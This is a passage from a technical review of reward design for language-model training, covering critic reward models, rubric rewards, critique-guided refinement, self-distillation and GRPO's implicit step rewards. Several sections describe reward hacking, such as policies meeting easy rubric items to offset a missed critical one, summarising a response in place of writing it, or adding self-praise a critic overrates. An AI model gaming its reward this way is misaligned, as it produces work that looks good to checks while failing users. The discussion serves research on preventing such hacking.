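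On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6 with summaries and 90.5 with the best two critiques. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, used as a judge, scored 84.1. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 3.7% to 4.7% over the reward model and 6.2% to 7.3% over the judge. Averaging over 32 critiques raised Critic-RM's two scores to 90.5 and 91.0, mainly by improving results on reasoning and safety. Nemotron-RM, a 340-billion-parameter reward model that writes no critiques, scored higher still, at 92.0.

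Yu and colleagues also used Critic-RM to pick the best of 16 answers, but they did not train a policy on its scores. This matters because accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimises against the critic, as the near-equal test results of Liu's two groups of judges show.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For open-ended tasks with no answer key, the critic often works from a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sort these designs by where the criteria come from. Constitutional AI, an early method of training on AI feedback, applies one fixed set of principles to every prompt. Other methods write new criteria for each prompt, and some revise them as the policy changes. One such system, EvoLM, moved from vague criteria such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific facts, such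 as the correct answer and how to derive it. The survey also covers rubrics for agents, images and speech, and ways to combine the grades, including weighted sums, learned combinations and a judge's overall impression.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria specific to each prompt. A language model reads a reference answer and lists the criteria for a good response, about 7.5 per question on average. It labels each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). A judge then decides whether the policy's answer meets each criterion.

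The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version that allows penalties:

$$R=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the answer and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative for a penalty. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes 1 the highest possible reward, and clipping raises any negative result to 0. In the following example, a user asks how to treat a minor burn.

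| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | +0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends butter or ice | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Reward (sum divided by 2.0) | | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Answer B contains more of the right advice, but the penalty lowers its score below A's. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, every token of A would have an advantage of +1 and every token of B an advantage of −1.

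Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, so the last criterion would become "avoids recommending butter or ice", with a weight of +0.9. Both sums would rise by 0.9 and the divisor would become 2.9, for rewards of 0.76 and 0.69. GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes, so the advantages would stay the same. The two versions differ only when a reward is clipped. An answer that only recommends butter gets 0 in both versions, but an empty answer gets 0 with the negative weight and 0.31 with the positive phrasing.

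A weighted sum brings back some of the problem that a single reward was supposed to remove, because the policy can earn credit for each criterion separately. An answer that never mentions running water can still get 0.5 for its advice about doctors and dressings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes how a policy can exploit this by meeting easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

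The criteria may also depend on each other. Explaining a drug dose deserves little credit if the dose is wrong, but a plain sum still counts it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts each grade based on related ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even independent criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence. If a judge's grade rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, the policy gains four times as much reward from meeting the first.

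### How well rubrics worked

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. In their best version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10, which replaces the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that graded without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific rubrics.

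Part of the gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts separated the two:

| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

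A rubric and a reference answer were about equally useful on their own, and combining them added roughly four points. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, which may favour policies trained on them. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main tests. The gain was smaller on GPQA, where neither problem applies.

The weights contributed little. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at anticipating the errors a policy will make. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing the rubric writer real failures. Small models produce answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model lists the ways those answers could fail as yes/no questions,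 each with a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then grades answers on each item from 0 to 100. If a program can check an item, such as whether a text contains three commas, the item's score is the average of the program's result and the model's grade.

The weighted average determines which of two answers is better. The policy then learns from the pair through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without sampling new answers during training. The table compares several ways of choosing the better answer, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. The first three benchmarks test whether answers follow detailed instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness.

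| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

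The checklist was the only source that improved all five scores. But the paper's title goes too far, since the Skywork model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the same judge is more informative because only the checklist differs, and without it the judge made the policy worse on every benchmark. Both reward models were more accurate than the checklist on most of RewardBench, which is another reason to interpret Critic-RM's results there cautiously.

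Checklists did not prevent reward hacking. In early runs, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

### A critic as the only reward

In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to a policy that proposes changes to machine-learning programs. The real effect of a change can be measured, but this usually means training a model, which takes a lot of compute. The critic compares the old program with the proposed change on every criterion in a list written for the task. It then weighs the criteria by importance and predicts whether the change will improve the result, worsen it or make no difference. After training on the outcomes of earlier changes, the 35-billion-parameter critic was right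 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the critic's first training critiques.

A comparison using a 9-billion-parameter critic supports examining the parts. After learning from Gemini's examples, a critic that wrote free-form critiques was 54.6% accurate, and one that went criterion by criterion was 55.6% accurate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both only for the correct final verdict. The free-form critic's accuracy fell to 40.3% as its analyses became shorter and more superficial, while the criterion-by-criterion critic's rose to 60.7%.

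In one experiment, the frozen 35-billion-parameter critic supplied the policy's entire reward. The critic wrote $k$ critiques of each proposed change, and the reward was +1 if the majority predicted an improvement and −1 otherwise. Bai and colleagues trained the policy for up to 160 steps, and it generally kept improving, more clearly at generating graphs than at designing clustering algorithms. They then fixed training at 40 steps and tried $k$ = 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. More critiques helped modestly, but going beyond 16 added little while computation kept growing in proportion to $k$, so they chose 16. Each of these sweeps covered only two selected tasks from a benchmark of 30, so they are weak evidence that it is safe to optimise against a frozen critic for long.

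The levelling-off is what statistics would predict. Suppose a critic's score for an answer differs from the correct score by a fixed error $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If the critiques are independent, the expected squared error of an average over $k$ of them is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging 16 critiques reduces the noise to a quarter of σ, and doubling the number to 32 reduces it only to about 0.18σ. Adding critiques does not reduce $b$. Majority votes behave similarly. If a critic judges a particular answer correctly in 60% of its critiques, a vote of 15 is right 79% of the time. If the critic is right in only 40%, the vote is right 21% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. A critic that overrates self-praise will usually overrate it in all 16 critiques, and the policy can learn to include self-praise in its answers.

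Bai and colleagues found that in about 30% of the cases the critic got wrong, at least 13 of its 16 critiques agreed on the verdict. Their main training runs therefore used the majority verdict only when at least 13 critiques agreed, and ran actual tests on the rest of the proposals. About 36% of proposals needed a test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 9-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 18.8 before training to 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every proposal was tested. The tests catch errors on which the critiques disagree, but errors on which at least 13 agree still enter the reward.

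### The same credit for good and bad steps

A single reward does not solve the credit assignment problem, even if it is accurate. In the burn example, the critic identifies the butter as the fault in answer B, but B's sound advice about running water gets the same advantage of −1. Shan and Shao list this as a drawback of whole-answer rewards. Grad2Reward starts from the same kind of rubric verdict but outperforms whole-answer rewards on HealthBench, which gives some idea of how much this drawback hurts performance.

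## The view that a policy should learn from the critic's words

In the burn example, the critic found the butter in answer B, but the reward of 0.55 did not carry that information to the policy. Supporters of learning from words want the policy to use the critique itself, because it can explain why an answer is bad and suggest how to fix it, which a score cannot do.

Rewards for individual tokens only partly meet this demand. A penalty on the word "butter" makes it less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that turning a critique into rewards for spans reduces the text to numbers again. They see text feedback as a middle ground between a single score, which carries little information, and a full demonstration, which is expensive to collect.

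The argument is strongest for questions that the policy always gets wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen2.5-7B model that had finished ordinary GRPO training and still failed 29% of 4,000 questions in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its answer was incorrect, it fixed 2% of the failed answers. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. When the model read a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o, it fixed 36% of the answers that had a usable critique. GPT-4o produced one for only 60% of the failed answers, so the rate over all of them was about 22%. The critiques could also supply solutions, as in the paper's example, which outlines a better method and ends with the correct answer.

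Users rarely supply a critique with their question, so the policy must learn to do without one. Rewarding it for a good second attempt may not be enough to teach this. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer, read a critique by the much larger Qwen3-235B, and try again, rewarding both attempts. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the trained model's first attempts were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% after training without critiques. First attempts improved from 12.5% to 95.0% on another type of puzzle, but on most tasks the two kinds of training gave similar results.

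### Learning from a rewritten answer

In critique-guided refinement, the policy rewrites its answer after reading the critique, and training makes the rewritten version more likely in response to the question alone. Critique-GRPO does this in four steps:

1. The policy writes seven answers to a question, and a rule checks each final result.
2. GPT-4o critiques each answer step by step and gives a verdict. If the verdict disagrees with the rule, GPT-4o writes a new critique.
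3. The policy rewrites each answer using its critique, and the rule scores the rewrites.
4. The training code adds one rewrite to the original seven answers, choosing a correct one if possible.

Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight answers. If the seven original answers are wrong and the rewrite is right, the average is 0.125, so the rewrite gets an advantage of +0.875 and each original answer gets −0.125.

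A good rewrite often contains tokens that the policy would seldom have written without the critique. To learn more from these, Zhang and colleagues apply a shaping function to the probability $p$ that the policy gives each rewritten token when it sees only the question:

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating $f$ gives a weight of $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$ on the update to the token's log-probability. If γ is 0.1, the weight is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, 0.25 for one with probability 0.1, and 0.08 for one with probability 0.01. The weight is therefore largest for tokens that are unlikely but not nearly impossible.

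The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, like Critique-GRPO, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 53.23 |
| GRPO | 41.18 | 63.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Critique-GRPO, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as the critique | 44.62 | 66.03 |
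| Critique-GRPO, with the verdict and the correct answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Critique-GRPO, with full critiques | 47.08 | 68.26 |

The comparison with GRPO is uneven. Both methods train on eight answers per question, but Critique-GRPO generates seven answers and seven rewrites, then uses the answer key to pick the best rewrite. It also requires extra compute for the critiques and drops GRPO's clipping and KL penalty. The three versions of Critique-GRPO share these advantages, so comparing them gives better evidence of whether the critic's words help. Full critiques beat a verdict alone by 2.5 points on one model and 2.2 on the other, a little over half of the total gain over Dr. GRPO.

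Shaping mattered at least as much. With full critiques but no shaping, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.95. But shaping also made the model worse on its training questions. With shaping, it failed 32.6% of them in all four attempts, compared with 16.8% without shaping and 25.9% after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues suspect that raising the probability of unfamiliar tokens encourages exploration but hurts performance on the training questions.

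Song and colleagues found another difficulty with rewrites. If the critiques make every rewrite correct, comparing the rewrites with each other gives them all an advantage of zero. They therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts from each rewrite's reward. If a quarter of the first attempts and all the rewrites are correct, each rewrite gets an advantage of +0.75. Their method raised first-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzles to 80.2%, but on MATH500, a set of competition problems, only to 54.8%, compared with 52.6% for GRPO. Replacing the critiques with a bare verdict lowered accuracy on both. A second method, which trains the policy to predict the critic's text as well as to answer, reached 88.0% on the puzzles and 56.7% on MATH500.

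### Self-distillation

A policy can also learn from a critique without rewriting anything. In self-distillation, the same model plays two parts. As the policy, it sees the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it sees the question and the critique, and gives probabilities for each next token of the answer that the policy has already written. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the loss

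$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to position $t$. The training code holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, so that the teacher doesn't drift towards the policy and ignore the feedback. Minimising this loss amounts to a policy-gradient update in which every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

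$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Answer 2 to 17 × 24, with its wrong total of 398, shows how a sentence becomes a signal for one token. Suppose the critic writes, "The final addition is wrong, because 340 + 68 is more than 400." If each number is a single token, the model might give these probabilities to the token after "total":

| Next token | Without the critique | With the critique | Advantage |
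|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| 408 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The KL divergence at this position is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.78. The critique barely changes the probabilities of the two correct multiplications, so their advantages stay near zero, whereas GRPO gave every token of this answer an advantage of −1. The update also raises the probability of 408, a token the policy did not write here.

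Scoring existing text takes much less time than writing new text, so the teacher adds little computation. Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems and reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. They matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated answers. But the feedback in that experiment consisted of error messages, failed tests and correct solutions from the same group of generated answers, so the result supports self-distillation more than critics. The gains are also not universal. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), which covers code for graphics processors, self-distillation scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it.

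In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave a language-model critic, QwQ-32B, a reference solution. The critic copied the policy's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and completed the solution in the policy's style. After training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.8% on the test problems when the teacher was given this critique, 30.6% when the teacher was given the reference solution instead, and 19.7% with GRPO. The reference solution used different wording and methods from the policy's, so it lowered the probability of correct steps along with wrong ones. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on them. The critique is also close to a demonstration, because it completes the solution.

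In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) used strong language models to mark errors in wrong answers, then compared the teacher's probabilities just after the first error with those after sound sentences. When the teacher had only the reference solution, its probabilities changed little more after errors than after sound text. When it had a critique by GPT-5.2, they changed most after the errors, and the policy's mistaken continuation became less likely. Finding an error requires comparing the answer with the reference, and the researchers argue that a model does this when it writes a critique but not when it only scores existing text.

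Their critiques quoted a few words from each faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quote mainly determined where the teacher's predictions changed, and the reason determined whether they moved away from the error. On logic puzzles, the full critique lowered the log-probability of the mistaken continuation by 0.62 standard deviations, while the quote alone lowered it by only 0.16. With a larger teacher, the quote alone made the mistaken continuation more likely.

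However, a better-placed signal does not always train a better policy. In a small 100-step run, adding critiques to GRPO raised accuracy on puzzles larger than those in training from 50.9% to 56.4%. A method that gave the teacher the reference solution reached 56.7% despite its poorly placed signal, and combining the two methods reached 60.6%. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared teachers that saw a full solution, only an answer, or unrelated material, and found that giving the teacher more detailed information did not consistently produce better policies.

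Two extensions aim to improve the teacher's probabilities. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the teacher to use critiques. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers to science questions, this method scored 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for the method of Hübotter and colleagues. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines self-distillation's token-level signal with refinement. The policy rewrites its answer from the last error onwards, and a teacher that sees the critique supplies the target probabilities for the rewritten text.

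### A weak critic for a stronger policy

The critic may not need to be very capable if the policy does most of the revising. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a weak model can help a stronger one by pointing out a missing condition or a case to check, even if the weak model can't solve the problem or judge the finished answer.

They first tested this without any training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. For instruction following (IFEval) and science questions (GPQA Diamond), the strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the weak model was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. For 60 AIME problems, the strong model was Qwen3-8B and the weak model was Qwen3-1.7B. A question counted as solved if any of the final answers was correct.

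The strong model has to write two answers to produce each revised one, so the last column shows how it did without a critic when it could submit twice as many answers.

| Benchmark | Final answers | No critic (%) | Weak critic (%) | No critic, twice as many answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1 | 61.61 | 72.11 | 67.99 |
| IFEval | 8 | 75.53 | 88.05 | 77.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.51 | 51.99 | 62.12 |
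| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 81.31 | 86.36 | 83.84 |
| AIME | 1 | 71.67 | 75.00 | 81.67 |
| AIME | 8 | 83.33 | 85.00 | 86.67 |

When the number of final answers was the same, the critic helped in every case, though the gain on GPQA with one answer was only about three questions. When the number of answers written was the same, the critic still helped on IFEval, helped on GPQA only with eight final answers, and did not help on AIME. The last column is a generous comparison because someone would have to know which of the extra answers was correct.

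Jin and colleagues also compared critiques of different quality. For each question, they picked one critique from a set of attempts and reused it for every answer. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had done the reverse. With 16 final answers on GPQA, the score was 92.42% with the best critiques, 87.37% with random ones, 83.33% with the worst and 83.84% without a critic. Bad critiques can therefore cancel the benefit of revising, although the difference between the worst critiques and no critic is only one question.

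On IFEval, even the worst critiques led to a score of 87.99%, compared with 77.82% without a critic. Much of this improvement may come from letting the model revise its answer, whatever the critique contains. Jin and colleagues did not run a control in which the strong model revised without a critique, which would have tested this.

Their training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), applies two filters before it learns from a critique. A critique passes the outcome filter if the strong model uses it to revise its answer and the revision is correct. It passes the rubric filter if it is relevant and useful as guidance. The second filter is necessary because a vague critique can pass the first if the original answer was already correct or if the strong model would have fixed it without the critique. OPCD then applies the self-distillation loss to the original answers whose critiques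 passed both filters. In each epoch, the updated policy writes new answers and the weak model critiques them.

Phi-4 trained on 2,500 instructions, with critiques from a Phi-4-mini trained on 2,500 others. Phi-4's average IFEval accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. This gain was about two-thirds of the improvement that critiques had brought at inference, and the trained model no longer needed a critic.

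The science experiment was less successful. Qwen3-4B trained on 129 GPQA questions with critiques by Qwen3-1.7B. On 121 other questions, its average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the final checkpoint. Jin and colleagues also report that the share of questions it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 70.25% to a peak of 76.86% at that checkpoint. Both improvements are probably smaller than they look, because the best checkpoints were chosen on the same questions used for the reported scores.

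### The other supervisor

OPCD's outcome filter needs a way to tell whether a revision is correct, so the weak critic is not the only supervisor. Jin and colleagues present their method as a way to supervise models on tasks that are too hard for the weak model to judge, but on such tasks the filter would need correctness judgements from another source. Where a correctness check exists, trainers could also use it as a reward for GRPO. Jin and colleagues did not train a policy this way or by any other rival method, so their results don't show how much the critiques add to the check. Their inference results are stronger evidence for weak critics in this respect, because the strong model revised its answers using unfiltered critiques.

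The other methods depend on similar help. Critique-GRPO rejects critiques whose verdict contradicts the answer key, and the critics used by Kara and Ersoy and by Maniparambil and colleagues had reference solutions. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much this information helps. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own answers during Critique-GRPO training, it averaged 68.13 with access to the correct answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic, and 66.09 without them. The lower score is still above the 64.46 for Dr. GRPO, which did use the answer key, so self-critique can help without outside supervision.

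### How a misleading critique does harm

In critique-guided refinement, the rule that scores the rewrite offers some protection against bad critiques. If a bad critique leads to a wrong answer, the rewrite earns no reward, and the main harm is wasted computation. But a rewrite that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still earns full reward.

Self-distillation in its basic form has no such check. If the teacher receives a critique that wrongly describes 408 as too high, it gives 408 a lower probability, and the policy learns to do the same, even though no score has rewarded the policy for this error. This differs from reward hacking because the policy is not rewarded for the critic's approval. But if a critic regularly criticizes a sound method, the teacher will make the policy less likely to use it.

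Kara and Ersoy found that even an accurate critique can make a wrong step more likely or a correct step less likely. When the critic quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher tended to copy the quoted step. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating it, the teacher shifted towards other wordings. Their critic therefore copies the sound steps and leaves out the faulty one.

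OPCD's outcome filter doesn't rule out such effects. It checks the answer the strong model writes after reading the critique, whereas training uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the original answer. A critique can lead to a correct revision and still push some of those probabilities in the wrong direction.

Wrong information may do less damage than these examples suggest. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compared teachers given correct solutions with teachers given incorrect ones. Both changed the policy's probabilities by about the same amount and in similar directions, because most tokens had nearly the same target under either teacher. On problems with images, the changes from a correct and an incorrect solution had a similarity of 0.72 over the whole answer and 0.67 over its last tenth, where 1 means the same direction.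 For two correct solutions, the figures were 0.77 and 0.74. The harm was therefore greatest near the end, where the incorrect solution's errors and final answer usually were. However, the teachers were given whole solutions rather than critiques, and a false critique of one step could concentrate its effect on that step.

The teacher can also pass on habits that make sense only with the critique or solution in view. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes policies that, after training with such a teacher, wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had received only a question. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that the same extra information can help models trained to follow instructions but harm models trained to reason at length. It suggests that information is safe to use when the policy could work it out from what it will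 see after training, and harmful when the policy would have to assume or memorise it.

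## The view that a checkable final result is enough

Every method described so far uses a critic's judgements in training, including the mistaken ones. Supporters of outcome rewards would rather spend the compute on generating more answers, which averages out the noise in individual scores. *VeriGate* (2026) also argues that outcome rewards are hard to hack if the checking rule is sound, whereas process reward models can be biased and hackable because they are learned.

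### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known case for this view, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer, or a program that passed its tests, and half was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer, and the policy began to check its work and try other approaches, although no part of the reward was for any of this.

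DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels written by models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining it takes more compute and complicates the whole training process.

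DeepSeek found that process reward models were useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra compute. It gives no scores to support this, and says its failures don't mean such methods can't work.

DeepSeek's first objection, that it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, doesn't apply to methods such as Grad2Reward, which score tokens. The second, that steps are hard to judge, depends on the critic, and critics have become more capable since DeepSeek raised it. The third, reward hacking, remains a problem but is not specific to step scores. It also led DeepSeek to avoid learned models that score whole answers when training on reasoning tasks, so it applies equally to a judge that gives a single reward.

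### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, which seems to rule out any credit for individual steps. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this impression is partly wrong. When several answers in a group begin with the same tokens, their advantages combine on the shared part. The four answers to 17 × 24 form a small tree:

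```
shared text                           answers   mean reward   advantage
"17 × 20 ="                           1,2,3,4       0.5            0
 ├─ "340; 17 × 4 = 68; total"         1,2           0.5            0
 │    ├─ "408"                        1             1             +1
 │    └─ "398"                        2             0             −1
 ├─ "320; 17 × 4 = 68; total 388"     3             0             −1
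 └─ "350; 17 × 4 = 58; total 408"     4             1             +1
```

Training on answer 2 lowers the probability of its two correct multiplications, but training on answer 1, which contains the same text, raises it by the same amount. These updates cancel, so only the addition, where the answers diverge, gets a net update. In a larger group, if most answers that began "17 × 20 = 340" were right and most others were wrong, the shared multiplication would get a positive advantage.

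The proof is short. Let $S$ be the set of answers that are identical up to and including position $t$. They all give the token at $t$ the same probability, so the gradient is the same for each of them and only their advantages need adding up:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t(\theta)=|S|\,\frac{\bar r_S-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t(\theta)$$

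Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar r_S$ is the mean reward of the answers in $S$, and $|S|$ is the number of those answers. GRPO computes the left side, and it would compute the right side if a process reward model had given the shared step a score of $\bar r_S$.

The equivalence holds only if all tokens in the group count equally and the policy is updated only once per batch of answers. The original version of GRPO doesn't meet the first condition, because it averages within each answer first and so gives less weight to tokens in long answers. The second condition matters because clipping can treat right and wrong answers differently after the first update. DeepSeek-R1-Zero met this condition only roughly, since DeepSeek split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 successive updates.

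The answers must also share some of their text, or the step reward is just the outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller measured how often answers overlap in this way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six answers per question, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, and with 36 answers none of 1,100 did. But a few identical opening words count as overlap, and a correct step that two answers phrase differently earns no shared credit. The shared portion also grew sharply as the policy's accuracy levelled off, so the hidden step rewards were most detailed when the policy had little left to learn.

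This result doesn't show that an explicit process reward is redundant, though it is sometimes read that way. The theorem rewrites the update that GRPO already makes, so any method that has beaten GRPO did so with GRPO's hidden step rewards already in place. Like a value function, the hidden reward reflects how often the policy succeeds after a step, not whether the step is correct, so the wrong multiplication in answer 4 still gets +1.

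Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in the hidden rewards. In one of their examples, six answers have a mean reward of 0.42, and three of them share an opening. One of these three gets a reward of 1, the highest in the group, but the other two get 0, so the mean for the opening is only 0.33. The update therefore makes the opening of the best answer less likely, with triple weight because three answers share it. To fix this, λ-GRPO divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. Across two small models, two KL settings and five benchmarks, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. Its accuracy on held-out training questions also peaked in less than half as many steps on average. However, many of the differences are within the margin of error, and the larger model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

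### More attempts in place of more detail

A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from, which is one of the main arguments for a critic. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, reply that such groups are often just too small. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

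$$P=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues argue that partial credit looks necessary in small groups of attempts because it gives different rewards to attempts that all failed.

Qwen3-14B was trained on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps over dozens of turns, and unit tests check the result. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each task, and an attempt earned a reward only if it passed every test. With the same limits on turns and text, the model's success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on software repair with 16 attempts at each task and up to 80 turns per attempt, improved from 31.3% to 47.9%.

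To see which settings mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld policy with one setting changed at a time. Cutting the group size to eight lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, though it also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. Removing the hardest tasks lowered the success rate by 6.0 points, which suggests that hard tasks are useful if the policy attempts them often enough. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed lowered it by 1.8 points, but this difference could be due to chance because each setting was run only once.

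We can learn little about critics from this last result. The share of tests passed is still one number for the whole attempt, so the experiment didn't test feedback on individual turns. It also used groups of 32, where partial credit should be least needed if the argument is right. The alternative to a critic also took a lot of computation, since 90 tasks with 32 attempts each, repeated for 90 steps, comes to about 259,000 attempts.

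### A comparison on video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested several kinds of feedback in one set-up. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, edited film trailers with tools for viewing clips, analysing sound and rendering video. It trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the researchers tested it four times on 81 tasks from six other films. There were four types of task:

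- In Content Selection, the policy picks the shots for a stretch of trailer.
- In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order.
- In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends.
- In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the result.

Fine Cut was by far the longest, with the untrained policy taking about 87 turns compared with 15 to 22 on the others.

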